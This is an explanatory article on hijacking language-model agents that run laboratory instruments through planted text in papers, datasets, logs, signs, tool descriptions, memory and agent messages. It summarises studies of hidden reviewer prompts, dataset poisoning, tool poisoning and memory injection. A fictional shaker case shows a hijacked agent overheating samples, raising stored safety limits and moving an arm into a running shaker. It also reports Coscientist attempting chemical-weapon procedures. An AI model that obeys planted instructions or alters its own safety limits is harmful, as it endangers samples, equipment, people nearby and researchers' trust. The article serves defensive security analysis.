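# Hijacking of language-model agents that operate laboratory instruments

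## What does it mean to hijack an agent that runs laboratory instruments?

A laboratory agent is a language model that repeatedly reads, decides what to do, calls a program and reads the result. These programs let it operate liquid handlers (robots that pipette), heaters, robot arms, lasers and microscopes. An attacker hijacks the agent by getting it to act for them while the researcher who started it believes the work is going as planned. Attackers usually do this by leaving an instruction in a paper, manual, dataset or log file for an agent to find. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They have studied it mainly in agents that handle web pages, e-mail and code, where a successful attack might leak a file or send an unwanted message. A hijacked laboratory agent can also ruin a sample, break a machine or injure someone nearby.

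### From a goal to a device and back

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to keep a plate of protein samples at 37 °C for 30 minutes, shaking, and then to measure it. The agent first writes a plan to put the plate on the heated shaker, set the temperature, start the shaking, wait, stop the shaking, and carry the plate to the reader. So far the agent has only produced text. For each step, the model then writes either a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, such as "set temperature to 37 °C", or code containing many such requests. An ordinary program receives this, applies whatever checks its programmers gave it, and passes the command to a driver, the software that turns a command into signals for one instrument. The heater warms up. A sensor reports 36.8 °C, the driver turns the report back into text, and the program adds that text to the model's input. The model uses this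 input to write the next step.

Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, printed the code for one full turn of this loop on a small real instrument, a lamp with three colour channels and a light sensor. He gave the model a tool description, the text that tells an agent what a tool does and how to use it, and asked for the light intensity at 515 nanometres with the green channel at 0.5. The model first replied with just the name of a function and a value for green. Kitchin's program looked the name up in a list, ran the lamp, received three numbers and sent them to the model, which picked out the middle one, 32,338, and reported it in a sentence. Only the program operated the lamp, and such a program can reject a model's request. The tool description declared each colour setting to be a number but gave no range, so any limit on the value had to be set elsewhere.

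Kitchin prefers tool calls to generated code for safety because someone can inspect a fixed set of functions beforehand. Generated code is more flexible, but it can do anything that the account running it is allowed to do. In one of his examples, he prompts the model to write a script that creates a second file of commands and executes it. He recommends that a person read such code before running it, but concedes that this may become impractical when there are hundreds of calls to read.

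AI systems controlled laboratory instruments long before language-model agents did. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. He also describes the robots Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened possible drugs. He credits Eve with the architecture of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and automated equipment carries it out. Adam stored its background knowledge and hypotheses as statements in logic, so a sentence planted in a paper could not have entered such a system unless a person had first translated it into logic.

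Language models removed that barrier. In April 2023, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that planned a chemistry experiment and ran it on a pipetting robot. The full account, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Nature* that December and called the system Coscientist. Its main module, the Planner, could issue commands to search the web, run Python, look up hardware documentation and run an experiment. In the central test, the robot had one plate of reagents and a second plate on a heater-shaker, a module that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. People carried the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. The agent searched the web for two standard coupling reactions, calculated volumes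 and wrote a protocol, which used the wrong method name for the heater-shaker. It then consulted the documentation, corrected the name and ran the protocol successfully. Chemical analysis found both intended products.

That correction makes an agent useful, but an attacker would exploit the same behavior, since text fetched from a document changed what the hardware did next. ChemCrow, the other well-known system of the period, worked the same way in a more regular format. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools and told it to write a thought, the name of a tool and an input for the tool. Generation then paused while a program ran the tool and returned the result under the heading "Observation". Through RoboRXN, a robotic synthesis platform at IBM, the agent made an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the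 platform's checker rejected a procedure, the agent revised it, for instance by adding solvent if there was too little, and tried again until it passed. Bran and colleagues count this as a gain because a person would otherwise have had to fix the procedure, and it is one as long as the checker's message has not been falsified.

*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, from December 2024, reports that a later assistant, CALMS, operated a real diffractometer (an instrument that reads structure from scattered X-rays or neutrons) once its developers had given it the instrument's programming interface as a tool. *AutoLabs* also mentions Chemist-X, which writes programs to control wet-lab robots, and ORGANA, a robotic assistant for chemistry experiments. These teams connected their agents to particular equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview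 of the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver specification that lets an agent discover and operate any device with a programmable interface. Agents can reach these drivers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against reading too much into the preview, because the demonstrations came from Anthropic and its partners, and a shared driver does not give a model an understanding of fluids or collisions. Still, if instruments take less work to connect, a single hijacked agent will probably be able to operate more of them.

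### One stream of text

Boiko and colleagues explain that Coscientist's Planner received both the researcher's request and the results of its own commands as "user messages". Text from web pages therefore reached the Planner in the same form as the chemist's instructions. In the coupling experiments, about half of what the agent retrieved came from Wikipedia.

Before a model processes anything, software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the retrieved documents and the instrument readings into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Newer systems label text from different sources differently, but the labels are themselves part of the sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process all of it, regardless of where it came from or how much that source should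 be trusted. The model's output is a continuation of that sequence. If the sequence contains a request from the researcher and, forty pages later, a sentence in a manual phrased as a request, nothing in the architecture ensures that the model will treat only the researcher's as a request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written website executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the surname separate so that the database engine cannot interpret the surname as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the sequence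 so far. He infers that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, though this is an experienced practitioner's judgment, offered without proof. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several lines of research that aim at a stronger separation, but agrees that delimiters, role labels and written warnings, though useful, do not currently make a hard security boundary.

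In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how labels affect the way several models represent text internally. They put identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect. Next they gave the models text written in the style of a user's message but labelled as tool output. If the models' internal representation had followed the label, the probe would have given "user" a probability near zero. For three of the models, it gave between 79 and 88 per cent. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make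 an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the cases with the least confusion and 70 per cent of those with the most.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds, and gives an injected command the authority of whoever it sounds like. This fits their evidence but may be incomplete. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also reports a readable role signal, which persisted when content and format changed, but finding the signal did not show how to change the agent's behavior. In long runs, editing it at a single position had less effect in later layers, while repeated edits or edits across a whole span of text did lower attack success. Edits that worked for one input channel worked poorly for others. A model might therefore have a usable signal that a sentence came from a manual and still act on the sentence.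 If so, teaching models to read role labels better would help less than the role-confusion account suggests.

Even a model that confuses sources badly is hijacked only if a hostile instruction reaches it and it follows that instruction. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the attacker needs control over some external data, and the instruction has to survive the application's processing on its way to the model. A program that extracts only a table of numbers from a paper, for example, may drop the planted sentence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, since a detector may pick up instruction-like wording that never influenced the response. In a laboratory, a program also has to let the command through, and a device has to be able to do harm with it. A defender can try to stop the attack at any of these points, including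 the last, where it no longer matters how the model interpreted the instruction.

### Jailbreaks, false data, stolen logins and mistakes

Several other problems can leave the same device at the same wrong temperature. They differ in who caused them, and a measure that works against one may not help with another.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Kitchin gives a harmless example in which he set up a model as an expert assistant for choosing instruments and then, as the user, told it to play an incompetent one. The model recommended an instrument that does not exist. Early safety work on science agents was also largely about users. In the Coscientist preprint, Boiko and colleagues asked their agent for the synthesis of controlled drugs and chemical weapons, and in four cases out of eleven it produced a procedure and tried to look up how to run it. A laboratory can respond by vetting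 its users and by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Neither measure helps much against hijacking, because the user is honest and the attacker's command may look as innocent as a temperature change from 37 to 65 °C.

Data poisoning means planting false facts rather than instructions. If a corrupted dataset gives 65 °C as a safe temperature for a heat-sensitive protein, an agent that sets the heater to 65 °C has followed its user's wishes and reasoned correctly from a false premise. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes an ideal model that reads untrusted content for information but does not let it change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. A perfect version of this defence would end hijacking by injected instruction, but it would not stop poisoning, because the model would still take in false information. King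 argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not set out to deceive the experimenter. That is true of the sample on the plate, but people write the papers, manuals and logs about the sample, and people can deceive.

An attacker with a stolen login can send commands directly to the instrument under another person's name until someone changes the password. A hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials, so the log shows the right account doing permitted things at a plausible hour. Security engineers call this kind of agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone without its privileges has tricked into using them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and tells designers to assume that an injection could, at worst, do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That is a sensible worst case to plan for,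 but a hijacker often has less control than someone with a stolen login, because planted text can't watch the instrument or adapt, and the model may ignore it.

The remaining category is honest error, which is probably the most common of these problems and the hardest to tell from an attack by looking at the device. Coscientist's wrong method name was one example. A more informative one comes from the biotechnology company Genentech, which in 2026 tested the automation of a standard protein assay that needs a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to work together. Foam caused errors in work with protein samples, and Claude, Anthropic's model, treated them as software bugs. Anthropic reports that Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to recognize a physical failure that only a physical correction could fix. Nobody had planted anything to cause the misdiagnosis, which Claude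 made while carrying out its assigned task.

The episode is relevant to hijacking in two ways. First, a limit that stops a device from overheating works equally well against mistakes and attacks, so a laboratory has reason to install one even if it thinks attackers are unlikely. Second, the agent is unreliable at recognizing physical damage. If an injected command spoils a sample and the measurements come out strange, the same agent may well look for a bug instead of suspecting damage. This is a single anecdote from a company's own announcement, so it is limited evidence, but it is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

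An attack differs from an error in that the attacker can choose a wrong value that does damage and passes the checks. Errors produce wrong values without that selection, and most of them are harmless or obviously absurd.

### A heated shaker, a robot arm and four commands

The following case is fictional, and later sections return to it. An agent runs a heated shaker and a robot arm. The shaker has a declared limit of 4 to 80 °C. A declared limit is a permitted range for a setting; it is kept outside the model, and a program checks each command against it before the command runs. The protocol is to keep a plate of heat-sensitive protein samples on the shaker at 37 °C for 30 minutes, then have the arm carry the plate to a reader. The material the agent reads for the task contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. Depending on the instructions, it sends one of four commands.

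| Command | What suffers | Who would notice | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Set the shaker to 95 °C (out of range) | With a working check, only the schedule. Without one, the samples and perhaps the plate | Anyone who reads refusals in the log. Without a check, whoever opens the shaker | A refused command leaves no damage. Overheated samples stay lost |
| **B.** Set the shaker to 65 °C (in range) | The samples, and any conclusion someone draws from them | No range check. A person who compares the log with the protocol, or who distrusts the result | The samples stay lost, and a false result may enter the records |
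| **C.** Raise the stored upper limit from 80 to 110 °C | No sample yet, only the protection against A | Someone who compares the stored limits with an earlier copy | The new limit stays until a person restores it |
| **D.** Send the arm for the plate while the shaker is moving | Plate, gripper and shaker, possibly a person's hand | Anyone in the room, at once. At night, perhaps nobody until morning | Spilled samples, and an arm that may be out of alignment |

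Command A is the case people tend to imagine, and it is the easiest to handle. The number 95 is outside the range of 4 to 80, and a few lines of code can detect that regardless of why the agent requested it. But the check has to be in the code. If the range appears only in the tool description, the model reads it as text alongside the hidden instruction and may follow either one.

B passes the check because the check covers what the shaker can do, not what the experiment needs, and other users of the same machine may need 65 °C every week. The feedback loop makes the problem worse because the heater reaches 65 °C, the sensor reading matches the command, and the step looks successful to the agent. Nobody has compared the command with what the researcher wanted. Zhu and Cai make the general point that verification has to compare the observed state with the objective the person delegated, and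 that asking the same model whether it thinks it succeeded is not enough. B can also outlast the run. Anthropic describes Claude learning to align a laser by trial and then saving the procedure as a script that runs without further reasoning. An agent that saved today's incubation the same way would save the 65 °C too, and every later run of the script would ruin a plate, even with no hidden text present.

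Command C does no immediate damage, so a researcher watching the experiment would see nothing wrong. But once the stored limit is 110 °C, command A is in range for every agent and user relying on the same record. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and the overheating can come weeks later, from a different document or an honest mistake. How much harm follows depends on the hardware. Raising the stored limit changes little if the heater cannot physically exceed 80 °C or has an interlock (a low-level mechanism that stops a device regardless of software commands).

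D contains no forbidden value. The arm is allowed to fetch plates and the shaker is allowed to shake, so a program that examines each command by itself will approve both. Zhu and Cai observe that, with software tools in general, a sequence of individually permitted calls can add up to an outcome nobody would permit. In a laboratory, that outcome may be a collision. A program can refuse D only if it can check whether the shaker is still moving when the arm receives its order, and a list of permitted ranges doesn't include that information. D is also the command of the four that an agent might most easily send by accident, by misjudging how long the shaker takes to come to rest. If a plate spills as a result, there is no general way to undo it, whereas a programmer can usually restore software to an earlier state, as Zhu and Cai also observe.

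## Where can an attacker place text that the agent will read?

In the shaker case, the agent sent its bad command because of text it had read. That text could have come from a paper, a dataset, an instrument's own output, a label in front of a camera, the description of a tool, or the memory and messages that agents share. These channels differ mainly in who can write to them. Anyone can post a preprint, but usually only people and programs with access to an instrument can write to its log. Researchers have also tested some channels more thoroughly than others, mostly with chatbots, coding agents or small vehicles rather than agents that run laboratory equipment.

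### Papers and preprints

An agent that plans experiments needs papers because they contain the temperatures, volumes and waiting times it has to choose. An author can put anything in a preprint, including text that a human reader will not notice.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 arXiv preprints, whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries (*'Positive review only'*, 2025, as copied in the AI Incident Database). The instructions were in white or microscopic type, which a person overlooks but a program extracts with the rest of the text. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, two contained both, and three contained an outline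 of strengths for the model to praise and trivial weaknesses for it to mention. The wording was often nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied it from each other. He calls his count a lower bound, because authors could have hidden text in the version sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper.

It is less clear whether these prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and could not show an effect. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives and rated the paper highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's own trial, a model kept giving criticism when the user had explicitly asked for it. But Lin also cites *Are We There Yet?*, a 2024 experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. These results are compatible because a model that already rates a paper highly has little room to raise its score, and a hidden request is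 less effective when the user has clearly asked for the opposite.

Conference organizers later unintentionally supplied better evidence. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) condemned the self-serving prompts, likening them to offering a reviewer a bribe, but accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI-written reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next year ICML hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling a model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models complied more than 80 per cent of the time. The organizers then flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model, and a person checked each review. The conference rejected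 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers.

In each flagged case, a model had evidently followed an instruction that its user never saw. This is indirect prompt injection at scale, on current models and outside the laboratory. However, the 80 per cent figure does not estimate how often an agent would obey hidden text telling it to run a heated shaker. The hidden text in these cases asked for two harmless phrases in a document that the user wanted written anyway, and an order to heat a sample would look more out of place.

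NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, adopted the same method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, saw some of the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the text in the conference's copy of her paper. Possible attackers therefore include anyone who prepares or hosts a copy of a paper, since they can add text without the author's knowledge, and a laboratory that trusts the author still has to consider where the file came from.

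Two studies have measured planted text outside laboratories. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) detected hidden prompts in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1 per cent. The study treats this as a conservative lower bound, although its detector had a precision of 86.1 per cent, so roughly one flagged résumé in seven may be a false alarm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 injected strings from the public web and reduced them to 363 templates, a few of which dominated, so much of the planted text in circulation is copied and generic. The 1 per cent figure is weak evidence about laboratories, because job applicants and authors gain directly when a model obeys them, whereas wanting to ruin a stranger's protein samples is a less common motive.

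In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that manipulation of AI reviewers has occurred in public and succeeded in experiments. All of that work concerns models that write about papers. An attacker could probably also use papers to reach an agent that runs instruments, because the text enters the model's input in the same way, but this is an inference.

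### Datasets and citation records

Agents look for data as well as prose, and anyone with an account can upload a dataset to a public repository. The dataset comes with metadata, usually a README file that explains the data and sometimes a script that loads it.

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when an attacker copies a real dataset, alters it and uploads the result. For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they made two false versions, one contradicting a finding that the original data supported and the other exaggerating it. They gave research questions to three widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Someone who had not falsified the data wrote the questions, which did not mention any dataset. To keep the false data from the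 public, the team used private repositories and changed the platforms' replies so that the repositories looked public to the agents.

The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22 per cent of 450 runs. In 49.56 per cent, the false result reached the agent's statistics or conclusions without a caveat or any sign of detection, which was the study's criterion for full success. Gemini CLI had the highest full-success rate at 62.0 per cent, followed by Claude Code at 55.3 and Codex at 31.3. Agents noticed a problem in 6.0 per cent of runs and usually attributed it to faulty methods or reporting. The study's percentages imply that they identified deliberate manipulation in about four of the 450 runs. One agent claimed that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, and others cast doubt on the genuine data because of criticism in the false README.

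When the researchers' question asked for a critical analysis, the rate of false conclusions fell from 61.33 to 26.67 per cent. The agents retrieved and used the false dataset less often, but they did not reliably get better at recognizing it. They searched four hosting platforms through functions that the experimenters supplied, so an agent that relies on ordinary web search might find the dataset less often.

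These datasets contained false claims but no commands, so the study measured data poisoning rather than hijacking. The README could also carry an instruction, and an agent may run the loading script with its own permissions, but the study tested neither possibility.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they told the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67 per cent of runs. When they had the agent audit each dataset, that figure fell to zero. In the audit, the agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked its downloads and similar markers, searched for statistical anomalies, compared it with related datasets and considered whether somebody might have manipulated it. The agent still used the false data in 40 per cent of runs, but always with a warning. Disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible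 values, were the most informative signs. The result is encouraging, but the forgeries took little effort to make, and Gyevnár and colleagues note that attackers can inflate download counts.

An attacker may instead tamper with search results. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. This needs more access than uploading a dataset, although they argue that manipulating search engines or contributing to a shared knowledge base could achieve something similar. In one set of tests, the agent had to judge whether a claim was true from ten retrieved passages. Five models gave wrong verdicts in an average of 7.9 per cent of cases without interference, 40.2 per cent with one false passage among the ten, and 55.8 per cent with three. False passages in a neutral, news-agency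 tone misled the models more often than scholarly ones with citations.

In another set of tests, the team took a network of 9,878 real papers and their references and added invented papers that cited each other in a circle. An agent that followed these references wasted steps even if it believed nothing in the papers. Newer models resisted false passages somewhat better than older ones, with a mean error rate of 42.5 per cent when half the passages were false, but they still entered the circles in 72.7 per cent of runs. That equals the average for the four older models that used their tools properly. A fifth older model seemed almost immune at 5.6 per cent, but it had followed references in only 8 of 450 runs and entered a circle in 7 of those. The experiments involved no laboratory equipment, but wasted steps could matter if a sample is sitting on a heater while the agent reads.

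### Logs, file names and screens

An agent has to read what the instruments report to run an experiment, whereas it can skip a paper. The danger comes from fields that hold free text, such as run comments, sample names, error messages and file names. A bare number such as 36.8 gives an attacker little room to insert instructions.

Many people may be able to write in those fields. On a shared instrument, anyone who booked it last week may have left comments and saved files. A collaborator who sends samples with a spreadsheet of names gets those names into the system without logging in. An agent asked to find out why last night's run failed will read the whole log, including entries unrelated to its task.

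An agent is more exposed if it works from the screen. Many instruments have no programming interface, so the agent has to look at the manufacturer's control window and use the mouse and keyboard. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on browser-based simulators of eight instruments, including electron microscopes and an X-ray diffractometer. At each step the agent received its instruction and a screenshot, and responded with an action such as a click, a drag or typed text. The best system averaged 0.814 on a scale where 1 means completing every subtask, compared with 0.924 for people. Agents can therefore already do much of this work, but everything in the window becomes part of their input, including any note the previous user typed there.

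LabOSBench measured competence and contained no injected text, so the risk from this channel is an inference. The nearest evidence is the work of Ye and colleagues on role confusion, in which several models internally treated text labelled as tool output as if it came from the user. A laboratory can narrow this channel more easily than most others, because the program that reads an instrument can pass on temperatures and status codes and leave out any comments the agent does not need. An agent that works from screenshots has no such filter unless someone blanks out parts of the image.

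### Signs and labels in front of a camera

A robot arm usually needs a camera to find a plate on a crowded bench, and a model that interprets the picture can also read any words in it. Anyone who enters the room can leave a note in the camera's view, and an outsider can write text on the label of a tube they send to the lab.

The evidence that physical signs can hijack agents comes from drones and cars. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes signs that a group led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie designed to redirect vehicles controlled by models that process both pictures and text. The group used generative AI to optimize each sign's wording, then adjusted its colour, size and position, which mattered less than the wording. They tested the signs on drones in simulators and on driving with real photographs, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and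 the open model InternVL. Attack success rates reached 95.5 per cent when a drone had to track an object, 81.8 per cent for driverless cars and 68.1 per cent when a drone had to choose a landing place. Printed signs in a university corridor also overrode the navigation of a small robotic car under different lighting conditions.

The corridor test matters most for laboratories because a printed sheet changed what a real machine did. The result may not carry over to a laboratory bench, though. GPT-4o is now an old model, the group had optimized the signs for the attack, and vehicles are normally meant to obey signs. A laboratory robot mostly needs a plate's location and identity. If its vision software returns only a position and a barcode number, the words on a note never reach the language model.

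### Tool descriptions, drivers and updates

An attacker can also put instructions or misleading claims into a tool's description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. The operator wants the agent to follow tool descriptions, whereas the agent is supposed to read material from the earlier channels for information. The poisoned description is present whenever the agent has that tool available, whatever the task, and telling the model to distrust retrieved documents does not cover it.

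Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, measured how often a tool's description alone can make an agent choose that tool. In an agent with a large tool library, software first compares the user's request with all the descriptions and passes the closest few to the model, which then picks one, so a malicious description has to get through both steps. The attackers in this study could publish a tool on an open platform but could not see the agent's other tools, its model or its users' requests, so they developed the description on a stand-in system. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96.43 per cent of cases. With StruQ, a preventive defence, the attack still had a success rate of 99.71 per cent. A detector that looks for unnatural wording, set to flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest descriptions, missed 85.71 per cent of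 the malicious ones produced by the same method.

Those numbers apply only once the malicious tool is in the library, and getting it there is hard in many laboratories. ChemCrow's developers gave it 18 tools, and a stranger could not have added another. Adding a tool is easier when the agent discovers tools through MCP, and common driver standards such as Anthropic's preview would extend discovery to instruments. Checking a tool's description once is not enough. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies of MCP in which a malicious tool changed its description after the agent had approved it. An ordinary vendor update can also replace an inspected description with unverified text, unless the vendor signs the new text and the agent's software verifies the signature.

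An attacker who can change a driver's code does not need to influence the model, because the driver can turn a request for 37 °C into a signal for 65 °C. Text matters more when the attacker can edit the documentation but not the code, for instance on a manual page that users maintain together. Coscientist corrected its heater-shaker command after consulting the documentation, which shows that an agent will act on such a page. The ArmedAgent attack tests also use device drivers and e-mail as channels.

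### Memory and messages between agents

Many agents keep notes between tasks. If several people share an agent and its memory, one user can leave text in it that affects another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that an attack named MINJA inserted entries into agents' memories with a success rate of 98.2 per cent, using only ordinary queries. The attacker therefore needs only a normal user's access, which in a laboratory might belong to a visiting student or a partner at another company. The success rate covers only insertion, and an entry does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. But Chu also cites work in which planted entries changed what agents did in later tasks.

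An attacker can get text into an agent's memory indirectly. The agent may read a planted sentence in a web document, save it as a useful finding and act on it weeks later in unrelated work. The log of the damaging run may therefore contain no suspicious document. Chu lists this among "production incidents" but names no actual case, so it is better to treat it as a plausible mechanism. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey measures attacks that build up across sessions. ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench, a test set for chemistry and materials agents, does include an attack on memory.

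An attacker's text can also reach an agent through messages from other agents. Suppose one agent reads papers and sends a summary to another, which runs the shaker. If the summary repeats a planted instruction, the second agent receives it as ordinary text, without warning signs such as white type or a dubious file. Chu warns that a compromised agent can spread an attacker's aims through a whole group in this way because the others trust it. Chu's paper is a survey that describes other kinds of agents second-hand, so applying the warning to laboratories is an inference.

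### Which channels are easiest to reach, and which have evidence?

| Channel | Access the attacker needs | Strength of evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | Posting a preprint, or handling a copy of someone else's | Strong for changing written reviews | AI reviewers. Inferred for agents that run instruments |
| Datasets and metadata | An account on a public repository | Strong for false claims, none from this study for commands | Coding agents doing research, without instruments |
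| Search and citation results | Control over what a search tool returns or draws on | Strong for wrong verdicts and wasted steps | Agents that check claims and follow references |
| Logs, comments, file names, screens | A login, or a sample or file whose name the instrument stores | Indirect | Inferred |
| Signs and labels | Entry to the room, or an object sent there | Moderate, mostly from simulators and photographs | Drones and cars |
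| Tool descriptions | A tool in the agent's library, or control of an update | Strong for the choice of tool | General agents. ArmedAgent adds drivers |
| Memory | Ordinary use of a shared agent | Moderate, second-hand | Other agents. One chemistry and materials benchmark includes it |
| Messages between agents | Control over one agent, or over what it reads | Weak, second-hand | Other agents. Inferred for laboratories |

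Papers and datasets are the easiest channels for a stranger to reach and among the best tested, but those tests ended in a review or a research conclusion. Of the experiments described in detail here, only the one with the robotic car showed planted text making a physical machine change course. A model that will insert a phrase into a review might not send a command to a heater, so success rates for one are a poor guide to the other.

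A laboratory also has more control over some channels than over others. It can fix the list of tools, clear an agent's memory between projects and keep comment fields out of the model's input, usually with only minor inconvenience. It can't block papers and public datasets as easily, because much of the agent's job is to find and use other people's work.

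## What have studies since 2024 found lacking in the safeguards of science agents?

The first laboratory agents could read almost any web page, but their developers designed the safeguards mainly to prevent misuse by users. The broader safety studies that followed have mostly examined malicious users and model errors. They seldom consider an agent deceived by something it reads, which limits what laboratories can learn from them about hijacking.

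### What the first agents checked

Bran and colleagues gave ChemCrow three safety tools. When a user requests a synthesis, the first automatically checks the molecule against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The agent stops if the molecule is listed, and a close resemblance to a listed molecule produces a warning. The second tool checks whether a public chemical database classes the molecule as explosive. The third uses a language model to summarize the molecule's hazards, and lets GPT-4 fill gaps in the database from its own knowledge if it indicates that it has done so. ChemCrow also asks for the user's permission before it starts the robot.

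The list check is ordinary code, so persuasive text on a web page can't make it ignore a match. But it checks only a molecule's identity. In the shaker case, all four commands would pass, because overheating a plate of protein or sending the arm at the wrong moment involves no listed substance. The request for permission might catch more if the planted text has already changed the plan by then and the user reads the plan closely.

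ChemCrow's literature tool puts summaries of passages from papers straight into the prompt of a model that can also request a robot run. This connection creates a risk that neither tool has alone, because the model might obey a sentence in a paper that orders a temperature change. A chemist who read the paper and then programmed the robot would ignore that sentence. Bran and colleagues thought extensive safeguards "not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks resembled those of the same tools used one at a time. That argument is fair for malicious users, who could search the same databases without an agent, but it fails for hijacking.

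Boiko and colleagues ran the Python code that Coscientist wrote for calculations in an isolated container so that it couldn't damage the user's computer. Code for experiments went on to the liquid handler or to a commercial cloud laboratory, where such a container gives no protection. The team also withheld the full code, data and prompts until the United States regulates scientific uses of AI. This makes the system harder for a malicious user to copy, but it doesn't protect an honest user whose agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions.

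In one test at the cloud laboratory, which involved no attack, the agent's code ran successfully but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. Checking whether the physical result makes sense is also one of the few ways to notice command B, in which the shaker holds a plate at the wrong temperature.

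### Should safeguards come before autonomy?

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, February 2024) argued that ChemCrow and similar systems dealt with particular dangers but had no systematic approach to safety. The longer journal version, *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), makes the same argument. Both are position papers, and the journal version states that the team neither developed nor tested exploits against existing agents.

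They classify each risk in three ways. The first is by the user's intent, which may be openly malicious, malicious but split into innocent-looking requests, or harmless with unintended consequences. The second is by scientific domain, which may be chemical, biological, radiological, physical, informational or related to emerging technology. The third is by what is harmed, which may be the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. If the agent in the shaker case mistakenly sent the arm too early and hurt someone's hand, that would be an unintended, physical risk to human health.

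A hijacked agent could send the same command, but the scheme has no suitable category for it. Because the user meant no harm, the case counts as an unintended consequence, even though an attacker intended it. The classification matters because Tang and colleagues want each kind of intent to have its own methods of detection and prevention. Methods suited to accidents look for likely mistakes, so they could miss an attacker who chooses an unlikely one. Tang and colleagues list unreliable research sources among an agent's weaknesses and note that misuse of tools can do more harm when adversaries mislead the agent. The journal version also cites work in which fabricated medical literature corrupted a database of medical knowledge. However, they do not give hijacking a separate category or its own defence.

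Their criticism of existing safeguards has held up better. They identified four gaps:

- Developers seldom restrict the set of actions an agent can take.
- Almost nobody had built models specialized in controlling scientific risk.
- Agents lack the expert knowledge to foresee hazards.
- Safety tests measured only whether a model refuses malicious requests.

The gap in restrictions on agents' actions matters most for hijacking, because a restriction blocks a command regardless of what caused it. The paper's example is a coding agent that may read files but not write them. A laboratory could let an agent read the shaker's stored limits but not change them, which would prevent command C.

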